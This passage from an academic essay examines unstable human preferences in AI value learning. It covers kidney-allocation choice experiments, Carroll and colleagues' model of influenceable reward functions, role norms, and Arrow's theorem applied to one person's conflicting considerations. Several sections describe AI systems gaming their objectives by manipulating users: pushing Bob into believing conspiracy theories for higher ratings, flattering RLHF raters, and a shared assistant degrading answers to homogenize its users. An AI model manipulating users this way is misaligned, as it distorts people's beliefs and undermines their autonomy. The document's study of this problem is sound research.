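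There is less direct evidence that AI systems change their users' preferences. Researchers have built formal models of systems that do this, and a 2020 experiment found that feedback could alter people's judgments about who should receive a kidney, according to Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made chatbots more sycophantic, and that people gave sycophantic responses higher ratings. This shows users influencing the system, and the system would be influencing their preferences only if the flattery then changed what they wanted.

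### The kidney experiment

The most thorough test of how often people change their answers to moral questions about AI comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Vincent Conitzer, the lead author of the 2024 position paper in favor of social choice, is among them. The researchers asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. They described each patient by eight features:

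- number of child dependents
- years of life the patient would gain
- years on the waiting list
- hours a week the patient could work afterwards
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney

The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 404 people had valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 of them completed all five.

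Each session had 60 comparisons. Six came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in random order so that participants would be less likely to recognize them. Two of the six were meant to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on the other seven features. Two were harder, and the last two were as hard as the researchers could make them, with four features favoring each patient. In one of these, A had waited longer, could work more, had no criminal record and had a healthier weight, while B had more children, would gain more years, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

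For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person departed from their more common answer. On average this happened between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on harder ones. People were also less consistent if they weighed more features or took longer to decide.

The 20% figure is similar to the 68% agreement in the chatbot test, because someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions about 68% of the time. On hard questions, people seem to be roughly as inconsistent about kidneys as they are about chatbot responses, although the chatbot test was very small.

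Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it depends on how difficult people found the choice and how they thought about it. This rules out noise that affects every question equally, but the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts more switching on close calls. Under that formula, a person whose values never change will depart from their usual answer 6% of the time if the gap between the patients' scores is about 2.75, and 20% of the time if it is about 1.4. The whole range could come from people with fixed values who find some choices harder than others.

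### Do people's values drift?

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model for each person and session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then measured how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient in 10,000 new comparisons, after correcting for chance. Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

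Models fitted to only 60 answers will differ somewhat even if the person doesn't change. Boerstler and colleagues measured this in a smaller, earlier study with ten sessions over two weeks. They simulated a chooser who followed one fixed set of rules perfectly, and models of that chooser from different sessions agreed about 88% of the time. Models of the same real participant from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed about 74% of the time.

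Roughly 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from the fitting. The other 8 could be revision or noise, because the simulated chooser never made a mistake. A fairer comparison would use a simulated chooser with fixed values who sometimes makes mistakes. The weak trend over time in the later experiment is better evidence of revision, since errors in fitting should not grow with the number of days between sessions.

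Keswani and colleagues also grouped participants by how consistent their answers were and how much their fitted models changed. They found 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. The stable people gradually put more weight on whichever feature mattered most to them. The weights of those who were unstable on both measures varied much more from session to session.

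This affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. For each person, Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on some of that person's answers and tested them on answers held back from training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also trained a single GPT-2 language model on half of everyone's pooled answers. The gap between the least and most stable groups was 5 points with this model, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group.

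A higher error rate doesn't show that a person's values have changed. If someone answers a question one way 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong 20% of the time. For the least stable group, however, models trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead they predicted, which noise at a constant rate would not cause. The increase was clear for three of the four sessions used for training and fell just short of significance for the other.

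### Why choices alone can't settle it

Keswani and colleagues' main conclusion is that a developer cannot tell from choices alone why somebody's answers changed. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what really mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

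Available methods make opposite assumptions about why a person's choices change. Some give recent choices more weight, which is sensible if people have revised their views. Others treat inconsistency as error and try to average it out. If someone picks A five times and then B five times, the first approach favors B and the second produces a tie. Keswani and colleagues point out that choosing between these approaches requires knowing how the person's preferences changed, and regard the lack of this information as a fundamental limit on learning from choices.

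Asking the same question repeatedly can show whether a change in someone's preferences lasted, but not whether it had a bad cause. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a dataset for testing personalized AI, uses a rule that treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible evidence of a real shift. But someone who gets tired in every session will keep contradicting their earlier views, and the rule could wrongly count this as a change in what they want.

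Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people are indifferent. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims might choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their views. The choice still matters to the patients, and a hospital that copied such choices would be deciding who gets a kidney more or less by chance.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out whether people had changed their minds for reasons. They showed 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then showed them the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other. The researchers then brought 241 of them back for a third round and used three tests:

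- A change of mind based on reasons should usually last. But people who had changed their rating once were more likely to change it again.
- People who like to reflect and reconsider should change more often. Scores on questionnaires and puzzles that measure these habits predicted almost nothing.
- People should be able to report that they changed their minds. Those who said they had done so after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

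This is fairly strong evidence that most of the changes were not reasoned revisions, at least over a week or two and for dilemmas of this sort. They weren't necessarily all noise, because moods or passing impressions could also cause changes that don't last. But a fifth is still large enough to matter, and a developer that averaged out every inconsistency would also erase the views of the people who had reconsidered.

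*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026) gives a reason for caution about resolving unstable preferences by asking people why they changed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices, but four times the experiment secretly showed each participant a response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants failed to object 91% of the time. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

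Some participants may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, and about 40% showed some awareness of it. Explaining a quick choice about an unfamiliar text is different from explaining a view you have held for months. Still, if people can give reasons for choices they never made, a plausible explanation does not prove that a change was reasoned. The kidney experiment supports this, since the most consistent participants seem to have named more features as important than their choices reflected.

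Explanations are more useful if someone can check them against other evidence. If a participant says that they now care more about how long patients have waited, their answers to new comparisons should reflect this, even a month later. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset that comes closer to allowing such checks. Participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys, reported events in their lives, explained why their forecasts of their own ratings had been wrong, and judged which changes would last.

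### Which kinds need a group

Four of the five kinds of instability can affect a person who never takes part in a vote. Someone with a private assistant can answer noisily, react to how the assistant words a question, change their mind over the years, and pick up tastes from the assistant. All the experiments above questioned people one at a time, and none involved a collective decision, so they are evidence of a problem that a developer would face with a single user.

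Of the five ways preferences can be unstable, only dependence on the collective process requires a group. With one user and no vote, there is no voting rule to change and no other voters to react to, so c cannot vary.

Influence by the system is not an exception, even when many people's votes have shaped the system. If an assistant trained on everyone's preferences makes its users more fond of flattery, other people's votes have affected each user's tastes through the assistant's behavior. An assistant that one engineer designed to behave the same way would have the same effect. The test is whether a person's answer would change if the voting rule or the other votes changed while the assistant they used stayed the same.

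## The reply that instability defeats every value-learning method

The parity reply relies on the fact that four of the five kinds of instability can cause problems even when an assistant serves only one person. To judge the reply, we need to know what makes an objection a special problem for one approach.

### When an objection counts specially against voting

Three tests are useful here:

- The one-person test: does the harm vanish when the same unstable person is the only one anyone consults?
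- The pooling test: if the harm remains, does combining many people's answers make it larger?
- The rival test: does some method that developers could actually use escape the harm?

An objection to voting is distinctive if a rival method avoids the harm and the harm either disappears when only one person is involved or grows when people's preferences are pooled. The complaint that voting leaves some people outvoted is distinctive, because nobody can outvote a person who decides alone, and giving people separate assistants would avoid the harm in at least some cases. The complaint that raters sometimes click the wrong button isn't distinctive, because a single user's slips also mislead a developer, averaging over many users makes slips matter less, and every method that relies on clicks has the same problem. That complaint is true, but it's no reason to prefer another method that uses clicks.

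The rival test matters because developers have to use some method. A flaw that every method shares might be a reason to build less capable systems, or none at all, but it can't help them choose between methods.

### The premises of the parity reply

The parity reply has three premises:

- Every value-learning method treats what people choose, rate or say as evidence of a target, such as what they really prefer.
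- If the target moves, or comes into existence only when someone asks, no such method can hit it.
- Aggregation starts only after developers have gathered evidence about individuals, so the damage comes before anyone counts a vote.

The reply concludes that instability is no special mark against voting models.

Even if all three premises are true, this conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that the harm remains in the one-person test, but a flaw that two methods share can be much worse in one of them. In the earlier example with 23 voters, one voter who swapped two options would have changed the Borda winner for everybody, whereas a user who wavers about their own assistant changes only that assistant. The parity reply therefore also depends on the claim that pooling doesn't magnify the harm, which the premises don't establish.

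In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) defends a strong version of the premise about moving targets. He argues that alignment is not well defined because it presumes "a sufficiently stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values". He separates three difficulties: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people actually want, and dealing with a target that changes.

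Change alone doesn't make preferences impossible to learn. If 5% of users change their minds about a question each year and a developer asks them all again every January, the developer's records are never more than about 5% out of date. The problem is harder if the AI system caused the changes, because asking again only collects the opinions that the system produced.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

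Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this problem for a single user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations the system can be in, the actions it can take, the chances that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The goal is to maximize total reward.

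Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything in the user's mind that affects how they judge the system, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one state to another. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. If the situation outside the user's head never changes, the total reward over H steps is

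$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta}(a_t)$$

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the system's action at step t, θ is a cognitive state, and R<sub>θ</sub> gives the score that the user would assign in that state. The formula doesn't specify which state's scores to use. This doesn't matter if the same behavior scores best in every state the user could reach, but otherwise somebody has to choose between the states.

In their main example, a user called Bob can be in one of two states. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories, and in his influenced state he believes them. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores are as follows:

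| Bob's state | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and uses the system for ten steps. The best policy depends on whose scores count:

| Whose scores count | Total if the system always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
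| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

If the system is scored by Bob's ratings at each step, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step, when he still hates them, and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Over two steps, showing them totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, but over three steps the totals are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work roughly this way, because the clicks they collect reflect users' preferences at the time.

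If only Bob's final preferences count, the system can raise its score by showing him conspiracy theories just once. He becomes a believer and, looking back, gives the outcome 100 instead of the 10 he would have given for peace and quiet. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary RLHF for chatbots, since a rater judges a response only after reading all of it. The response can therefore sway the rater through flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions.

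Relying on the initial Bob's preferences looks safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the preferences it is judged by. This protects him here, but if he starts as a believer in conspiracy theories, the system keeps him one. If he drifted back to his natural state on his own, the system would show him more conspiracy theories to make him believe again. Retraining might not help, since Bob, as a believer, would tell the developers that he likes things as they are.

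A system that optimizes for someone's initial preferences can also have an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He doesn't expect poetry to make him happy, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. A system that serves his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every step −10 once he is a poet.

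### Other ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The other five are attempts to avoid these problems:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on the way they would have developed anyway, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
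| Constrained real-time | The user at each step, but the system must leave their development as it would have been | In most of the examples, the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic | The user now, with no thought for later steps | The system gives up long-term planning and still serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the user that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to justify the pick, and the system may still lead the user away from that version |
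| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become; each must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | With Bob, the system can only do nothing |

A myopic objective doesn't solve the problem, because short and long planning horizons reward different kinds of influence. A system that planned only two steps ahead would not change Bob, because the reward for changing him would come too late. But it would recommend clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and only later makes users stop trusting the recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

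Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. The "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". ParetoUD permits influence only if no version of the user would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. It would allow a tutor whom students welcome both before and after their lessons. But it gives a veto to every version the user could become, including versions that nobody would want to consult.

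Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that a better formula could not pick the right version of the user in each case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once a nudge has energized her, she scores nudges 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would say that the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the scores and on how actions change the user's state has to treat them the same way.

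This is the best support for the parity reply, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how each version of the user would score every action. That assumption removes Großmann's problem of finding out what people want, but the problem of choosing a target remains, even with one user and no vote.

Carroll and colleagues built their examples by hand to show that each objective can fail, which doesn't mean that every method fails all the time. They don't estimate how often real users disagree this sharply with their past or future selves, and their objectives do well in some of the examples. Carroll and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when they change.

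### An extra temptation with many users

Carroll and colleagues mention one problem that appears only with groups. Parkes and Procaccia (2013) proposed making collective decisions over time by considering how each decision would affect later preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy under this approach could begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if these led people to agree later.

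Suppose that three people share one assistant. Two of them like brief answers and one likes chatty answers, and each person gives the assistant one point for every week in which they get the style they like. Brief answers earn two points a week. Now suppose that two weeks of answers nobody likes, which earn no points, would make all three people prefer brief answers. The assistant would then earn three points a week, and it would earn more in total than by giving brief answers from the start if the arrangement lasted more than six weeks (15 points against 14 after seven).

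If each person had their own assistant, the three assistants would earn three points a week from the start and would gain nothing by making the users alike. A system with one user can still gain by making that user easier to please, but a shared system has another reason to change its users when they disagree. This harm is distinctive on the tests above because it does not arise with one person or with separate assistants.

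The problem also affects only some kinds of voting. The shared assistant has a reason to change people because it maximizes their future approval. If the three people voted once on a style and the developer fixed the assistant's behavior to match the result, the assistant would gain nothing from later agreement. The example is theoretical, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim that any company's chatbot changes people for this reason.

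### Later attempts to govern influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran take up Carroll's model and object to preference satisfaction in general. They describe four layers of preferences: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, as when someone works long hours to support their family and then has no time for them. An AI system that aims to satisfy preferences needs to know which layer takes priority.

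Voting comes up only when Kanwal and Tran review how researchers have responded to failures of alignment. One group looks for a better objective for each person, and another combines the objectives of many people. Kanwal and Tran criticize both in much the same way, for not dealing with how preferences change. They say the challenges "intensify" with many users, because people's preferences develop together through shared environments and social feedback. But they give no measurements, and people with separate assistants would still influence one another, so their claim does little to show that voting is worse than its rivals.

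Their own proposal is to maximize an estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints. The system should keep the person's layers of preference from conflicting too much, and the person should endorse the result afterwards. The system should also limit how far and how fast it changes the person, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

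Requiring endorsement afterwards doesn't protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran judge it from the person's final state, and by then he believes the conspiracy theories. A limit on influence could protect him, but if influence is measured against doing nothing, the same limit could stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Kanwal and Tran allow other comparisons, and suggest a human tutor as the standard for education. A human trainer might be the standard for Diana, which would make nudging her acceptable. The constraint on factual beliefs separates the two cases most clearly, since conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate and exercise wouldn't affect Diana's.

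This improves on the eight objectives because it uses information the scores leave out. But somebody still has to choose the comparison and decide how much influence is too much, and Kanwal and Tran leave both choices open. Their system also has to estimate well-being from behavior, feedback and language, so it still treats human responses as evidence of a target, and the parity reply applies to it too.

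*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends these ideas to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. In its model, each person's values change through random exploration, the influence of neighbors, and experience of what works in current conditions. The assistant gradually updates its own picture of the person's values and pulls the person toward that picture.

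The model's equations give a simple result if we leave out neighbors and random changes. Suppose the values that suit current conditions move steadily by a distance v at each step. In the long run, the person trails behind them by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here w is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls them, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of them. With w = 0.1 and no assistant, the person is 10 steps behind. Adding an assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 puts them 30 steps behind. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, they are 12 steps behind. The assistant's picture always matches the person as they were slightly earlier, and the assistant pulls them back toward that earlier state.

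In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit the world. They may therefore keep trusting an assistant while both their values and its picture of them become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and warn that alignment that doesn't adapt could lock in old values.

Nobody votes in this model, so it further supports the claim that instability is a problem for single users. But it assumes that each moment has a best set of values, and it measures how far people lag behind that set. Carroll and colleagues found no way to establish such a set for Bob, and Tomašev and colleagues say that their model makes no ethical prescriptions.

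There is some evidence that AI systems can change minds in the way these models assume. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. That reduction is the reverse of what happens to Bob, and many people would welcome it. Both experiments concern opinions and beliefs, which are only part of what people want from an assistant.

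### Aiming at norms instead of preferences

The parity reply is much weaker against methods that don't try to discover anybody's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow normative standards that suit its social role. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A system's stakeholders should negotiate and agree on its standards, which can differ between systems.

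Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise changing preferences mainly as a problem for alignment with one person. They think it is unclear what alignment means once a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts. They object to combining many people's preferences for other reasons: the results may not track people's welfare, exact optimization is intractable, people have incentives to misreport, and one combined target fits badly with the many uses people have for AI. This division supports the parity reply's claim that instability is a problem before anyone combines preferences, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both kinds of preference-based alignment.

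We can also use role norms to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A good news assistant doesn't promote falsehoods, whichever version of Bob is reading. A good personal trainer encourages clients who have asked for help with exercise, even when they are tired, and stops if they cancel. People could dispute either norm without deciding which version of Bob or Diana is the real one, because the dispute would be about what news assistants and trainers should do.

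An agreement sets a standard rather than measuring one that already exists. When a tenant signs a lease, the lease sets the rent. The tenant might have accepted a slightly different figure on another day, but that doesn't make the lease an inaccurate estimate of a rent hidden in the tenant's mind. In the same way, if people agree that an AI tutor should give hints before answers, their agreement makes this the standard. In that case, the parity reply's premise that methods treat responses as evidence is false, and its premise about moving targets doesn't apply.

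But agreement has no general advantage over voting, because people can vote on norms too. The winner of a mayoral election takes office even if voters would have chosen someone else a week later. A ballot on whether tutors should give hints first could likewise set a rule without being treated as a measurement. A pooled reward model is different, because RLHF treats raters' picks as measurements of a reward. Norms therefore give a reason to stop using people's answers as estimates of a hidden ranking, whether the answers come from one person or millions, but not a reason to stop counting votes.

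Alignment methods can also depend on measuring preferences in less obvious ways. Millions of people can't meet to negotiate norms, so a developer might predict what they would agree to, and that prediction would depend on evidence about people who may change their minds. Developers also have to turn norms into model behavior. One method, constitutional AI, has a model use written principles to generate training feedback. Großmann objects that written principles are also imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and that a model has to apply them to situations nobody foresaw.

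People's judgments about whether a model's responses follow a principle will vary too, but "Which response is more honest?" is a narrower question than "Which response do you prefer?". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current practice for confusing judgments about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. Someone whose mood affects how much they enjoy a joke may still judge consistently whether a response contains a false claim, though this would need testing.

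### Whether norms are steadier than preferences

There are good reasons to expect norms to be steadier than preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research that finds broadly similar abstract values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, across cultures, and describe these values as relatively persistent. In the follow-up by Kirk and colleagues, most people stood by their general wishes about AI after nearly two years, but people often gave conflicting answers about their favorite chatbot in a single sitting. People also have a reason to keep an agreement that doesn't apply to a passing preference, because others have made plans that rely on the agreement.

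However, much of this steadiness comes from the norms being general. People can agree for decades that a chatbot should be fair and still disagree about whether a particular answer about abortion is fair. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that abstract values shape choices but don't uniquely determine them. A developer deciding on a particular answer has to interpret the norm, and the instability can reappear then. More specific norms, such as giving hints before answers, settle more cases but are easier to regret.

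Norms also change. Großmann points to views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago but that people may now find unacceptable. He adds that AI systems may shift the standards by which people judge them, for example by making people more willing to accept AI that acts independently. He finds aligning AI with principles from a fair process more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but he thinks it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

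Großmann's reply shows that norms don't remove the need for difficult choices, but not that norms are as unstable as preferences. People could disagree about what makes a process fair while the standards it produces change much less often than their opinions of individual chatbot responses. None of these authors compares how stable the two are. Doing so would require asking the same people, over several years, to judge responses and to vote on the rules for producing them.

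Stability can also be a fault. Tomašev and colleagues treat norms as solutions to the problems of living together in particular conditions, so norms that suited one decade may do harm in the next. Developers can renegotiate them, but if AI systems have shaped what people expect, renegotiation has the same weakness as asking Bob again, because the people deciding whether to keep the old norms will have spent years with assistants that followed them.

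## One person's changing preferences as an aggregation problem

Role norms settle some cases without anyone asking what a user prefers. But a developer who wants an assistant to follow its user's preferences has to decide what to do when those preferences conflict. A stronger version of the parity reply starts from this problem. On this version, a person whose preferences differ between times, moods or considerations is like a small electorate, so serving even one user means combining conflicting rankings. On this view, instability doesn't refute the social choice framing, because it brings single-user alignment under the same theory.

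### A majority cycle in one person

Suppose that Nadia asks an assistant to help her choose an apartment:

| Apartment | Monthly rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 50 minutes | 600 square feet |
| B | $1,000 | 20 minutes | 500 square feet |
| C | $1,100 | 35 minutes | 700 square feet |

Nadia ranks the apartments A, B, C by rent; B, C, A by commute; and C, A, B by size. These are the same rankings that produced a majority cycle among three voters. If she prefers whichever apartment is better on two of the three counts, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An assistant that showed her two apartments, then compared her choice with the third, could steer her to any of them by choosing which pair to show first.

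Buchanan expected individuals, though not groups, to have preferences free of cycles. But each of Nadia's three rankings is consistent, so she isn't obviously more confused than a city council.

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that cycles should be expected when people judge by several criteria. According to Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), May tested whether people really choose in cycles by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z, two at a time, with no ties allowed. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. Seventeen students (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

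If the students had tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter of them, or 15 of the 62, would have produced cycles. The 17 observed cycles are therefore weak evidence by themselves. But coin tosses would send about half of the cycles in each direction, and all 17 ran in the direction expected if students chose whichever option was better on two of the three criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria caused the cycles. However, the other 45 students gave consistent rankings.

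Other researchers found less evidence of inconsistency. The economist Andreas Papandreou tested a looser, probabilistic kind of consistency and found that at most 101 of 810 cases violated it. The sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, then asked them again two months later. Rose counted 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. Moscati reports that Rose attributed the cycles to carelessness and random error.

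Rose's crimes had no built-in conflict of criteria, so this doesn't contradict May. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a recent preprint closer to May's subject, had participants choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Models without cycles explained their choices better than models that allowed cycles. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering noise as an explanation. Cycles within a person are probably uncommon in everyday choices. The parity reply doesn't depend on their being common, though, since people with conflicting considerations have to combine them somehow even when no cycle results.

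### Arrow's conditions inside one head

In 1986 the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in an essay titled *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. Faust complains of having two souls in his breast. The formal step is to put a person's considerations, or "souls", where Arrow had voters. If there are n of them, the person needs a rule F that turns their rankings into one overall ranking:

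$$\succeq \; = F(\succeq_1, \succeq_2, \ldots, \succeq_n)$$

Arrow's conditions carry over easily. Nadia's rule should work however the apartments compare. If one apartment is better on every count, she should prefer it. Her choice between A and B should depend only on how those two compare on each count, and no single consideration should always decide the ranking. Most people would also expect an individual to have a complete ranking without cycles, so the theorem is harder to dismiss here than in politics. Its proof doesn't depend on the voters being people, so no rule meets all the conditions.

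A simplified case shows why. Suppose that Nadia gives her three considerations equal standing and has no bias toward any apartment. In the table, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three considerations, so she has to treat the three pairs alike. If she prefers the winner of each pair, her preferences form a cycle, and if she prefers the loser, they form the same cycle backwards. Her only consistent option is to be indifferent whenever two apartments split the considerations two to one. Now change the apartments, so that she ranks them A, B, C by both rent and size, and C, A, B by commute. A is better than B on every consideration, so she must prefer it. But A and C split two to one, as do B and C, so she must be indifferent within each of those pairs. To be consistent, she would then also have to be indifferent between A and B, which contradicts her preference for A.

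The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned the assumption that individuals are the easy case in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991). He describes the usual argument for it, which is that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, an observer can work out how much they value each outcome and explain what they do as an attempt to get the most value. This is guaranteed only for people whose choices fit the axioms. An observer who watched Nadia go round her cycle could not find values that explained her choices in this way.

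She can escape the cycle by considering how much each difference matters to her, which Arrow's conditions exclude. Suppose she would pay $40 a month to cut ten minutes from her commute and $100 for another 100 square feet. Apartment B then leaves her $80 a month worse off than A, and C leaves her $40 worse off, so she should take A. But if a week of late trains raises the amount she would pay to save ten minutes to $100, B becomes $100 better than A and C becomes $50 better. Her preferences are still unstable, but the instability now comes from changes in the weight she gives her commute.

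### Pettigrew's group of selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses weights to deal with values that change over a lifetime. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) starts from his decision about whether to adopt a child. He expected that becoming a parent might make him value time with a child above time with friends, which he did not do beforehand. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and possible future selves, in which the present self is the "Chief Executive Officer" and decides for all of them.

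Pettigrew considers counting the selves' rankings, for example by Borda, but thinks this wastes information about how strongly each self feels. So he averages their utilities, which are numbers for how much each self values an outcome. An option's value is

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here s is a way things could turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks s is if they choose a. U is the utility that the self at time i gives to choosing a and having things turn out that way. The weights α add up to 1 for each s. Only the present self's beliefs count, because all the selves want true beliefs and the present one can use evidence about what the others think. Pettigrew argues that values have no such shared target, so a decision that ignored the other selves' values would be unfair to them.

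His main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then value that job at 10. Suppose her past selves get no weight, her present self gets α, and her future self gets 1 − α. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), while the conservation job is worth 5 whatever α is, because it would not change her values. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

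The result is sensitive to the numbers. Pettigrew says police work will suit the later Aneri only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her now, but 10 against 5 seems a much bigger difference. If the later score is 6, she should join only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight.

Scores like these make sense only if both selves use the same scale. Pettigrew rejects setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, because people could then raise the score of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome. He relies on memory instead. The later Aneri might remember how much she once preferred one job to another, and judge that her liking for police work has grown by that amount. Strangers can't remember being each other, so strength of feeling should be easier to compare within one person than between people, although a big enough change could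 make even one's own past hard to judge.

### Objections to the weights

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little guidance because it hardly restricts the weights given to a person's selves at different times. Suppose Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should sign depends entirely on the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's present memories and values, which favors signing.

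Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same reasoning implies that she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but it can accommodate almost anything, and the moral judgment, rather than the theory, would justify the extra weight.

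Another objection is that if people give their present selves more weight, the weights shift as time passes, so their decisions can work against each other. Suppose someone pays a little in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of a free one to *In the Heights*, then pays again in the afternoon to swap back. They end up with the ticket they could have had for nothing. Giving all selves equal weight forever would prevent such reversals, but people would have to give selves fifty years away, whom they might barely recognize, as much say as their present selves. Pettigrew thinks this would alienate people from their own decisions. He accepts the risk of paying twice, since no fixed set of preferences would do better in every situation.

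### How far selves resemble voters

Aggregating preferences across one person's selves differs in several important ways from aggregating them across voters, and some of these differences make the single user the harder case.

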